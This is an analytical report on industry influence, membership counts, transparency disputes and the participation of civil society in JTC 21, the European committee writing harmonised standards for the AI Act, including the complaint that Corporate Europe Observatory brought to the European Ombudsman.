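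Two months later, on 14 March 2025, the committee's task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation, sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many people answered or what the categories meant.

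Both counts could be accurate. The word "independents" could account for most of the difference, because a self-employed consultant might well choose it. Suppose that the 143 people on the LinkedIn list had filled in the questionnaire themselves, and that the 29 outside the four groups were all public officials or independents. Those 29, the academics and civil society would total 65 people, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants also described themselves as independent, the total would be 72, just over half. Business would then have gone from a majority to a minority with no change in the committee's membership.

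The two counts also cover different people. The questionnaire reached registered members, including those with no online profile, but its results depend on who replied. Members who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to reply to a survey about it.

Neither count measures who does the work or whom the consultants represent. An officer on one national AI committee, who asked for anonymity, told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there follow the work in practice and that at most five write the standards. If three of those five worked for large companies, the number of academics on the mailing list would matter little.

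National standards bodies, rather than the experts in the working groups, vote on the final text. Each body takes its position from a national committee. A few committees publish their member lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4%. Industry also had more than half the places on the British committee, where two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. These lists cover only three countries, but France's standards body is one of the most influential in Europe.

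### One company, several delegations

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people who worked on European AI standards. Only some gave their names, so the evidence is much stronger for some routes of influence than for others.

Of the ways a company can gain influence, joining the standards bodies of several countries at once has the strongest evidence. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Dornier also recalled an expert defending a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standards work, described the same strategy. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all appear on the published lists for both the French and the British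 committees. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

This is within the rules, and colleagues may honestly agree. But it can mislead a convenor judging whether there is consensus. Seven people from seven countries speaking in favour of a clause sounds like broad European support, but if the convenor knew that all seven worked for one company, it would look more like a single comment repeated seven times.

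Company employees can also lead national delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 at Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary took place at a university in Bath. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but one anonymous expert said that a skilful delegate can still abstain in a way that makes everyone else object. This may well be true but is nearly impossible to check.

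The evidence about consultants is much weaker. Anonymous sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and the researchers found that Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on JTC 21. Nobody has publicly documented a case that identifies the consultant, the paying client and the clause the client wanted, and the lack of disclosure makes such a case hard to find. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for the Commission to improve the committee's transparency.

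Shrishak said that company policies become first drafts. Work often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, he said, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the text from the start. He gave no example of a policy that JTC 21 adopted. His account is plausible, because someone has to supply a starting text and few volunteers have one ready.

### The pull of international standards

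Many JTC 21 standards are based on existing texts. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of its projects, an unusual step for a standards committee. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated from the overview that more than a third of the planned standards were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. It identified the editors of seven of the international standards, six of whom worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. It also reports that a Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was the editor for the corresponding work at JTC 21. An editor mostly writes down what the group has agreed, but the group's later discussions start from the editor's wording.

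Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to the international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Companies want similar standards partly because a firm that sells the same system in 30 countries does not want to document it twice. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements with ISO and IEC that give priority to international work where it meets European needs. By December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI. A preference for adopting them is therefore normal in European standards work and isn't by itself evidence of a plan by technology companies.

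An ISO standard can consist of recommendations, though, and when Europe adopts one for AI, only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity. An anonymous expert who worked on both committees said that lobbying by technology companies had limited many of the international AI texts to recommendations. The same expert described a "big push" from the US and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, but the Commission rejected the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the work on quality management by more than a year.

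Some of the people it interviewed suspected that companies had caused such delays on purpose to keep the work at the international level. No document supports this. The committee has never written a standard about fundamental rights and was given less than two years, which could also explain the delays.

### What the interview studies and the review add

Two academic studies looked at the same people with less of a campaigning purpose. Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, drew on interviews with experts on JTC 21. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated by their lack of time and money. The technical specialists found the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing and were under pressure to deliver quickly.

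The thesis also offers an explanation for vague standards that does not depend on lobbying. Gornet concludes that, out of caution, standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and so end up repeating the principles that the standards were supposed to make concrete. She expected that JTC 21's main standard, on trustworthiness, might largely restate existing ethical and legal requirements. She also writes that large multinational companies are over-represented and have considerable influence in the European bodies. But a committee of engineers with no company employees might have written something just as general if nobody on it felt entitled to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

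Roberts and Ziosi reported a similar pattern from 50 interviews, in which technology companies place experts on several national committees, although their study covered international standards and used bias in language models as its case. They deliberately interviewed people with varied positions, including users of standards and members of rival bodies, because those who write standards have an interest in there being more of them. This makes the complaint about multiple committees more credible than if it came only from campaigners. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever taken part in, which suggests that business has dominated many other committees even more.

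The Commission's own review looked at the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, read all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. They used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for outside assessors. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product and not to the competence or resources of the company behind it. (The last criterion fits badly with Article 17, which is about how a provider runs its business.)

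The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission has not published the comments, and its summary does not show whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. Too general seems more likely, given Gornet's findings. The officials compared the drafts with the law without considering who had proposed each passage, so they would have made the same comment on a clause that a company had weakened as on one that a committee had left vague through fatigue.

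The Commission assessed the AI standards itself, although it had relied on outside consultants for earlier standards. One of those consultancies was Ernst & Young, which has clients in the industry and people on JTC 21. The Commission confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards.

### Did companies change the text?

There is solid evidence that companies are present in JTC 21, and fairly good evidence, from named witnesses and published lists, that some of them coordinate across delegations. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a company's influence changed the content of a clause in a JTC 21 standard.

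The best-documented dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001. If large technology firms did push for it, they lost, because JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. adamleonsmith's newsletter post about the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, called it a "home-grown European Standard". According to the anonymous expert who sat on both committees, the experts had agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what suited the Act and depart from it elsewhere. Firms that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 did not lose everything, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers them a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports.

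The companies seem to have lost mainly because the Commission had made clear it would refuse to cite the international standard, so the threat of a veto probably mattered more than the balance of the committee. The procedure may also have worked, with a committee that had many business members still writing what the law required. If the veto threat was decisive, the Commission's supervision protects the text best where a conflict with the law is easy to see. Few officials would reject a standard because its method of measuring bias was somewhat more convenient for a large company than another reasonable method.

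The definition of risk comes closest to a text that suits companies, but it came from ISO, not JTC 21. It let firms weigh people's rights against opportunity and profit, and the anonymous expert said that nobody on the international AI committee had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. A trade unionist or a human rights lawyer would probably have objected at the start, so this is better evidence that such people were missing from the committee than that a company got its way.

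A researcher could compare the final version of EN 18286 with the draft that went out for public comment, which DIN (2026) sells from €149.80. This would show which requirements became weaker or stronger after the public comments, but not who asked for the changes or what happened earlier in the working group, when most of the text took shape. Even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. An official who suspected a company of rewriting a clause could therefore trace the proposal only to a national delegation, such as Ireland's.

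### Expertise and the politically contested questions

The Commission defends a large role for industry. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and most of them work for companies. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and requirements protect people only if engineers can carry them out. If JTC 21 had to write a test for software that detects tumours in scans, it would be foolish to leave out people who had built such software and seen it fail. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation partly agrees. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details out of the law has some advantage, but that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

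Both kinds of decision can occur in the same clause. The US "four-fifths rule" treats a selection process as possibly discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer's software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is exactly 80% and the software passes. With 39 women it fails. An engineer can explain that a gap of this size among 200 applicants could easily arise by chance, and can calculate how many applicants a fair test needs, but this expertise does not make anyone better placed to decide whether the line should be 80% or 90%. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain, so even governments that broadly agree about discrimination draw the line in different places.

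Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission itself write "common specifications" for politically contested matters. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts as law under Article 41 of the Act, and following them gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. In the Act as adopted in 2024, they are a fallback. The Commission may use them if, for instance, the standards bodies miss a deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is expected soon. Yeung and Shaw's proposal would make them the normal way to settle politically contested matters.

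The strongest reason for doing so is accountability. National governments would vote on a common specification, the European Parliament could question the Commission about it, and anyone could read it for free. Voters could indirectly remove from office the people who set an 80% threshold. The proposal would also relieve JTC 21 of the choices that, according to Gornet, it has been avoiding. One chapter of her thesis argues that AI standards should not set thresholds at all.

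There are good objections to having the Commission write the specifications for contested subjects. Companies would lobby the Commission instead of the committee, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes the Act as a heavily lobbied law that came out severely watered down. A dozen officials managed to review the drafts, but writing and updating specifications for every contested subject is a much larger job. Somebody would also have to decide which subjects are contested, and a company that expected a better result from JTC 21 would describe its subject as purely technical. Gornet found that even terms that look technical carry value judgements, so people would constantly dispute the boundary.

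She would prefer standards for particular uses of AI. This could reduce the problem, because a hospital and a recruiter need different things from a test, and a requirement that has to suit both tends to be vague. It would also mean many more committees, and large companies could staff them all more easily than anyone else unless the EU paid for others to attend.

For now the Commission is staying with the standards bodies. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans for common specifications, might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the general rules on European standards that would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. Under the proposal, common specifications would be a back-up for late standards, a smaller role than Yeung and Shaw want. If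 JTC 21 delivers a standard on time but it is too vague to enforce, the Commission will have to decide whether to refuse the citation. If it refuses, providers would face the December 2027 date without a standard to follow.

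## The complaint about undisclosed interests in the European AI committee

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of JTC 21 on LinkedIn because nobody would give it a list. On 12 May 2025 it used the public's right under EU law to see documents held by EU institutions, and asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It also sent the Commission a paper by an outside lawyer, who argued that work on harmonised standards must respect the transparency and participation rights in the EU treaties.

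The Commission answered on 28 August, 108 days later. It said that the responsible department "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July. The complaint became case 1974/2025/MIK.

The word "directly" matters because European Commission officials could open the minutes on somebody else's website, and it is a fair legal question whether that counts as holding them. In January 2025 the Commission had told the same group that the committee puts its minutes on an online platform after each meeting. According to the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman, five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act and a few of their colleagues have access to the committee's folders there. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked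 the Commission to review its answer, and gone to court if it was refused again, but it did not ask for a review.

### The complaint and the Commission's reply

The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of everyone who develops harmonised standards, and to make consultants declare their interests and the clients they represent. It also wanted the minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups made public, and a better balance of interests among the members.

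Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions, which appear in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, and asked to inspect a list of the committee members' names and affiliations. The Commission had written in January that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

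In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and called its role central before, during and after the drafting. It complained that a sentence from its January answer had been quoted without the next one, which described its power to refuse a finished standard. But the January answer had called that power the only one it had, so the Commission had changed its position on its responsibility. It did not agree to any of the demands for publication.

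### What participants must and need not reveal

JTC 21's platform lists each expert's name, contact details and the national standards body that appointed them. A work email address may reveal an expert's employer, but it doesn't reveal a consultant's clients. The patent policy is stricter, since experts must tell the committee about relevant patents they know of.

CEN and CENELEC present a code of conduct at the start of every meeting. Participants promise that if they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they will reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. This resembles the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Under a separate rule, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the standards work.

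For example, an expert from a charity might notice that three delegates who want a weaker clause all work for one company. She can tell a journalist that several people argued for the weaker clause, but the code does not let her name them or the company. This probably helps explain why so many of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources were anonymous. The code does not stop experts from talking about themselves, and the copyright policy lets authors keep using their own contributions if this does not harm the joint text, so a company could probably publish its own proposals.

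In January 2025 the Commission suggested that anyone interested could register with their national body and ask to take part. They would then receive the minutes, but could not share them outside the committee. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The public can use these to find out what the committee is working on, but not who proposed what.

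### The rules for the Commission's own expert groups

The complainant wanted rules like those the Commission applies to its expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The Commission adopted the current version of those rules in 2016.

| | JTC 21 | Commission expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Names of members | Visible to participants | Public register |
| Employer or organisation | Not on the platform | Public for member organisations |
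| Personal interests | No public declaration | Public declaration from people appointed in a personal capacity |
| Agendas and minutes | Visible to participants | Public, with exceptions |

The European Commission called these rules unsuitable for standards work. It said that experts must declare they have no conflict of interest, so companies that provide AI systems could not take part and the committee would lose their knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but the 2016 rules require the declaration only from people appointed in a personal capacity. Companies, unions and charities can join as organisations under their own names and are not expected to be neutral. The expert group that advised the Commission on AI from 2018 had 52 members, including employees of Google and IBM.

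The European Commission's *setting up the group of experts 'High-Level Forum on European Standardisation'* (2022) created an expert group to help set priorities for standards. The public can therefore look up who advises on which standards Europe needs, but not who writes those standards.

The Commission's only comment on publishing JTC 21's membership or papers was that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members earn money by selling standards. Detailed minutes might reproduce text that those national members hope to sell, but it is hard to see how a list of committee members' employers would reduce their sales.

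### James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

Both sides relied on two rulings by the EU's top court. The first concerned a youth centre in Dublin, where floors and ceilings cracked after the builder, James Elliott Construction, used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The Irish courts had to decide whether the rock met the contract, which referred to a harmonised standard, and they asked the EU court whether it could interpret such a standard. In 2016 it held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it.

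In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the EU's top court overturned it because it found an overriding public interest in letting people read texts that are part of the law. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the ruling threatened a lucrative business for private standards bodies.

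Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if a harmonised standard is law, the principles of openness that apply to law should also apply to how the standard is written. It saw an overriding public interest in knowing who the experts work for, because the AI standards affect fundamental rights.

The Commission replied that a draft is not yet law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that minutes and experts' contributions are not law either, so under the 2024 ruling there "cannot be" an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Without such an interest, the Commission must refuse access to documents whose release would harm commercial interests, and it said releasing preparatory papers would harm those of CEN and CENELEC.

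The point about drafts is sound, because the court wanted people to be able to read the rules that apply to them, and a draft does not apply to anybody. The argument about minutes is weaker, because people may have a good reason to see who influenced a text even if the minutes are not law. In 2015 the same court ruled in a case about pesticide guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency. EFSA had released outside experts' names and comments but refused to say which expert had made which comment. The court overturned that refusal because critics had raised doubts about the experts' links to industry and the public needed the information to check their impartiality.

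The Commission's argument about commercial harm is also broad. In a dispute over a risk report by the social media platform X, Anjinho rejected a similarly broad presumption against disclosure. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, she insisted that the Commission must itself assess what is commercially sensitive. However, EU law requires X's report to be published eventually, whereas no law requires a standards committee to publish its minutes.

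The strongest obstacle is that the right of access covers only documents that exist and that an EU institution holds. EFSA knew which expert had written which comment, but the platform does not record the employers of JTC 21's experts, so there may be no document to release until somebody collects that information.

The standard EN 18286 became part of EU law, by the Commission's own interpretation, when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026, and the Commission must release a copy to anyone who asks. The minutes of the working group that wrote it are still not public.

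### The decision of November 2026

Anjinho was not satisfied with the reply on transparency. In a letter signed on 30 April 2026 and published by the European Ombudsman in May as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the 2024 ruling concerned finished standards and that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for such documents.

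Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration, which is an EU institution's failure to act lawfully or respect the principles of good administration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society participation. She also stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

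The suggestions do not bind the Commission. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that has brought its own complaints, notes that the Ombudsman cannot enforce her decisions. A suggestion is also milder than a formal recommendation, which follows a finding of maladministration and requires a detailed answer within three months.

Corporate Europe Observatory had accused the Commission of failing to comply with rule of law principles, but an independent official who had seen confidential papers did not find a breach. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, so her decision does not show that their rules are acceptable. It also leaves open whether the public has a right to see the experts' affiliations or the minutes. An EU court could decide that if someone requested the documents again, asked for a review of the refusal and then sued.

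The Commission has some means to act on the suggestions. Its request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could also ask for a public list of experts and their employers. The two bodies can refuse a request, but both receive EU money and owe much of their importance to harmonised standards. Lawmakers could also add a disclosure duty to the general regulation on European standards, which the Commission proposed to change in October 2026. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC suggested a different amendment that would bar standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights. That would make it less important to know who is on the committee.

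### What a disclosure rule would show

Much depends on the wording of the rule. Suppose the Portuguese standards body has appointed a self-employed consultant in Lisbon to JTC 21. She earns €90,000 a year, including €36,000 from a large cloud company for security audits. She pays for her standards work herself.

| What members must disclose | What the public list shows for her |
|---|---|
| Appointing body (as on the platform now) | Portugal's standards body |
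| Employer | Self-employed |
| Anyone who pays for their standards work | Nobody |
| Any client that provides over 10% of their income | The cloud company |

Only the last rule reveals the connection. The American rule on sponsors would miss it too.

A list of employers would still be a considerable improvement. A convenor could see when experts from several delegations share an employer, and outsiders could settle the argument over how many of the committee's members come from business. If 200 experts each spent half an hour a year on a form, the whole committee would spend only 100 hours a year.

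The complainant also asked for working documents because neither list would show whether anybody changed a clause. With only a list of affiliations, people might assume that a company with four experts got what it wanted.

Disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker in an expert committee, whose members can argue back and ask for evidence, as the people in the experiment could not, but a convenor should not assume that declaring an interest makes it harmless.

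### Privacy and frank discussion

A person's employer is personal data, and the Commission gave data protection as one of its reasons for withholding the member list. In 2010 the EU's top court upheld the Commission's decision to black out five names in the minutes of a meeting about beer imports, because the importer who wanted them had not explained why it needed them. The applicants in the EFSA case did explain their need, and they won. The rulings suggest that names can become public when there is a specific reason to check for bias. Corporate Europe Observatory could probably show such a reason for people who write rules on discrimination.

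Requiring consultants to disclose their clients is more difficult, because a consultant may have signed a contract that forbids her to name them, and some consultants would leave the committee rather than ask permission. A rule could let them describe a client ("a cloud provider with over €1 billion in revenue") instead of naming it, though this could conceal that two consultants work for the same company. Charities should also have to disclose their funders, because a foundation that pays for a campaigner's time may have its own interest in what the standard says.

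The case for confidential discussion is stronger than the case for confidential membership. An engineer might admit in a closed meeting that her company's product would fail a proposed test, which the committee needs to know. She would be less likely to say so if competitors and regulators could read it in the minutes. A delegate who has taken a position in public may also find it harder to compromise.

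The Council, where the EU's national governments meet, made this last argument when it refused to say which countries had proposed which changes to a draft law. In 2013 the EU's top court rejected the refusal because the Council had not shown that naming the countries would do real harm. The comparison is imperfect because governments, unlike engineers, answer to voters. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, may be a better comparison. It publishes its mailing lists and minutes with people's names, and large companies still send engineers. But its standards are free and rarely have the force of law, so its participants have less to lose from openness.

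CEN and CENELEC could publish members' names and employers and record proposals by delegation or employer without transcribing the debate. That would keep most of the benefit of closed meetings.

### Why it differs from patent disclosure

Anyone can look up a patent's owner and text, so a committee can compare the patent with a draft clause. Commercial interests are harder to track because they are usually relationships, which may begin or end between two meetings. A consultant who has no conflicts in March could have a developer as her main client by June, and the declaration she made when she joined would then be out of date.

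The committee can also deal with a patent by asking for a promise to license it or by choosing another method. It has no similar remedy when a developer wants a weaker clause, and excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who know how the systems work. Disclosing interests helps mainly by letting others weigh what they hear and letting outsiders check the result afterwards.

A rule requiring consultants to disclose their clients is harder to enforce than one requiring patent owners to disclose their patents. A patent owner who hides a patent reveals the omission by later suing for royalties, whereas a consultant who hides a client never has to reveal it, and the client has no reason to. But companies also declare many irrelevant patents as a precaution, and a large consultancy might likewise list several hundred clients, which would be of little use to a convenor.

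The judges in the Rambus case criticized the memory-chip committee for never properly defining what its members had to disclose. A duty to disclose interests would also need a clear definition. If CEN and CENELEC used the complaint's wording and asked experts to name "the clients they represent", the consultant in Lisbon could truthfully name none.

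## Small firms, consumers and unions in AI standards work

Few members of JTC 21 speak for consumers or workers. A public list of members' employers would show this, but it would not bring in more such members. To do that, the EU relies mainly on paying four organisations to take part. People in standards work call them the Annex III organisations, after the annex to the EU's 2012 regulation on standards that sets out the conditions they must meet. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, and the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) represents environmental groups.

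### What the four may do

CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, lists the rights of these organizations. They can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, with the same rights as the other experts. They see the working documents and can comment on drafts at the public enquiry and the final vote. ETUC staff, who presented part of the slides, were happy with this automatic access, which ISO does not give them.

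None of the four can vote, but each can file a favourable or unfavourable "opinion" on a draft. The national bodies see these opinions while they are voting, but they don't count in the result. ETUC described this right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. To influence the votes, it would need people on the national committees, and it pointed out that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each national member of CEN and CENELEC.

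The table shows how active each organisation is on AI and how much EU funding it receives on average, as the European Commission reported to the European Ombudsman. The last column is a rough calculation.

| Organisation | Activity in JTC 21 | EU money per year | Full-time staff at €100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Convenes Working Group 2 | €1,650,000 | 16.5 |
| ANEC | Has experts in all the working groups | €1,370,000 | 13.7 |
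| ECOS | Follows the work but seems not to join technical discussions | €833,000 | 8.3 |
| ETUC | Leads the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 | 3.7 |

The money covers all their work on European standards, not only AI. ETUC also works on standards for hairdressers' gloves, face masks, emergency stop buttons and wind turbines.

### How many experts €4.2 million can pay for

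The calculation assumes that a full-time employee costs €100,000 a year, including social contributions, office space and travel, and that each organisation spends all its EU money on staff. ETUC's 3.6 full-time standards staff provide a rough check. The close match may be partly luck. ETUC may add its own money, and the 3.6 excludes its 14 to 17 experts on technical committees.

The real numbers are probably lower, because the organisations also have to coordinate their members, publicise their work and report on how they spent the grants. If that takes a third of the money, the four can afford about 28 people instead of 42. If a fifth of them worked on AI, five or six people would have to follow the 35 or so documents that JTC 21 planned, or about six each.

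Even one document can take a lot of time. In late 2025, the working group on risk management was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. At 15 minutes each, discussing 400 requests would take 100 hours. For someone who costs €100,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, attending those meetings would cost about €6,250, not counting preparation.

ETUC calls this a "pay to play" system. Companies that sell AI products can recover the cost of their standards work from sales, unlike unions and charities. ETUC therefore joins a committee only if the standard directly affects workers, it has a suitable expert and it can afford to stay for several years. The Commission told the Ombudsman that EU funding covers most of what the four organisations spend on standards. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the funding is sufficient, because an organisation that can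 spend only what it receives has to turn down work it can't fund.

### What they have gained

SBS convenes Working Group 2, which writes the risk and quality management standards. This is the most important position that any of the four holds. A convenor can decide how long the group spends on an objection and when it has reached consensus. In October 2025 the group agreed unanimously on the draft quality management standard that became EN 18286. However, a convenor should be neutral, so SBS can make sure that small firms are heard but can't use the position to push through an exemption for them.

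SBS and ETUC also proposed the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC chairs it, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined him as co-chair in 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The group meets monthly, and a few industry representatives and Commission officials take part. It produces the newsletter, which had just over 100 subscribers in mid-2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024). The newsletter had about 500 by the time of the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

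The task group's survey of JTC 21 also asked members how much time they spent on the work and how well they knew the AI Act and fundamental rights. These answers would be better evidence of who does the work than a list of members. The task group presented the results and some proposals at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, but both are on the internal platform.

It is much harder to trace a change in a draft to one of the four organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC's AI task force reviewed the drafts on risk and quality management in June 2025 and sent its comments to Working Group 2. Many others also commented, and no public record seems to link any of ETUC's comments to a change in either text. In October 2025, ANEC published a checklist for judging whether a standard protects fundamental rights. Applying it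 to the public draft and the final text of EN 18286 could show whether the standard moved in ANEC's direction, but would not prove that ANEC caused the change.

JTC 21 has also approved a project on measuring the environmental impact of AI, which is the sort of work ECOS exists to promote. However, the newsletter does not name the proposer, and the Commission's description of ECOS suggests it may have been someone else. As with Microsoft, a text that suits ECOS does not by itself show that ECOS influenced it.

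### The cost of speeding up

In October 2025, the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees all the committees, took emergency measures to speed up the AI standards. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC may now publish it without a final vote. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the board also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

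Both measures probably reduce the four organisations' influence somewhat. Without a final vote, they have one chance to file an opinion instead of two. Small drafting groups suit people whose employers can release them for several weeks, though the groups must send their texts to the full working group for final comments. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates about working methods and who may take part.

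The measures were meant to speed up standards that companies were waiting for and that were already late. Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. But speed also changed what went into the standards. Working Group 2 set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Such a catalogue could help outsiders notice when a company had overlooked an obvious danger.

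### Twenty-three organisations on cost and time

SBS represents small firms in general. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 AI developers in Europe. These organisations had between five and about 4,000 employees and included Mistral, which builds general-purpose models, and the defence company Helsing.

Developers of high-risk systems expected compliance to take about €100,000 a year in staff costs and 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the study, reports the costs less carefully, as starting at about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized firms.

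These figures are forecasts made before any harmonised standard for the AI Act existed. They mostly measure the cost of complying with the law, which companies would have to do even if there were no standards. A clear standard could lower that cost, because a company without one may have to pay lawyers and engineers to argue that its own method is good enough. The study did not estimate the cost of sitting on a standards committee.

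Most interviewees thought that putting a single standard into practice takes about 12 months, even with outside help, though at the time they expected to have six to eight. Lawmakers have since moved the deadline for recruitment software and similar systems to December 2027, which gives companies more than 13 months to prepare for EN 18286. But if the Official Journal cites any other standard for those systems after 2 December 2026, companies will have less than 12 months to prepare for it.

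Only a small fraction of the organisations interviewed actively took part in standards work. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly", and several thought the process favoured large companies. The interviews are good evidence that small firms take little part, since a firm knows whether it attends, but much weaker evidence of what happens in the meetings, because most of the people interviewed weren't there. Smaller AI developers have also objected to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

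Kilian and colleagues also write that large US technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of these committees, but they give no count. Corporate Europe Observatory's LinkedIn list does not support this for JTC 21 itself. Even together, the employees of US companies and all the consultants on that list make up about a quarter of the 143 names.

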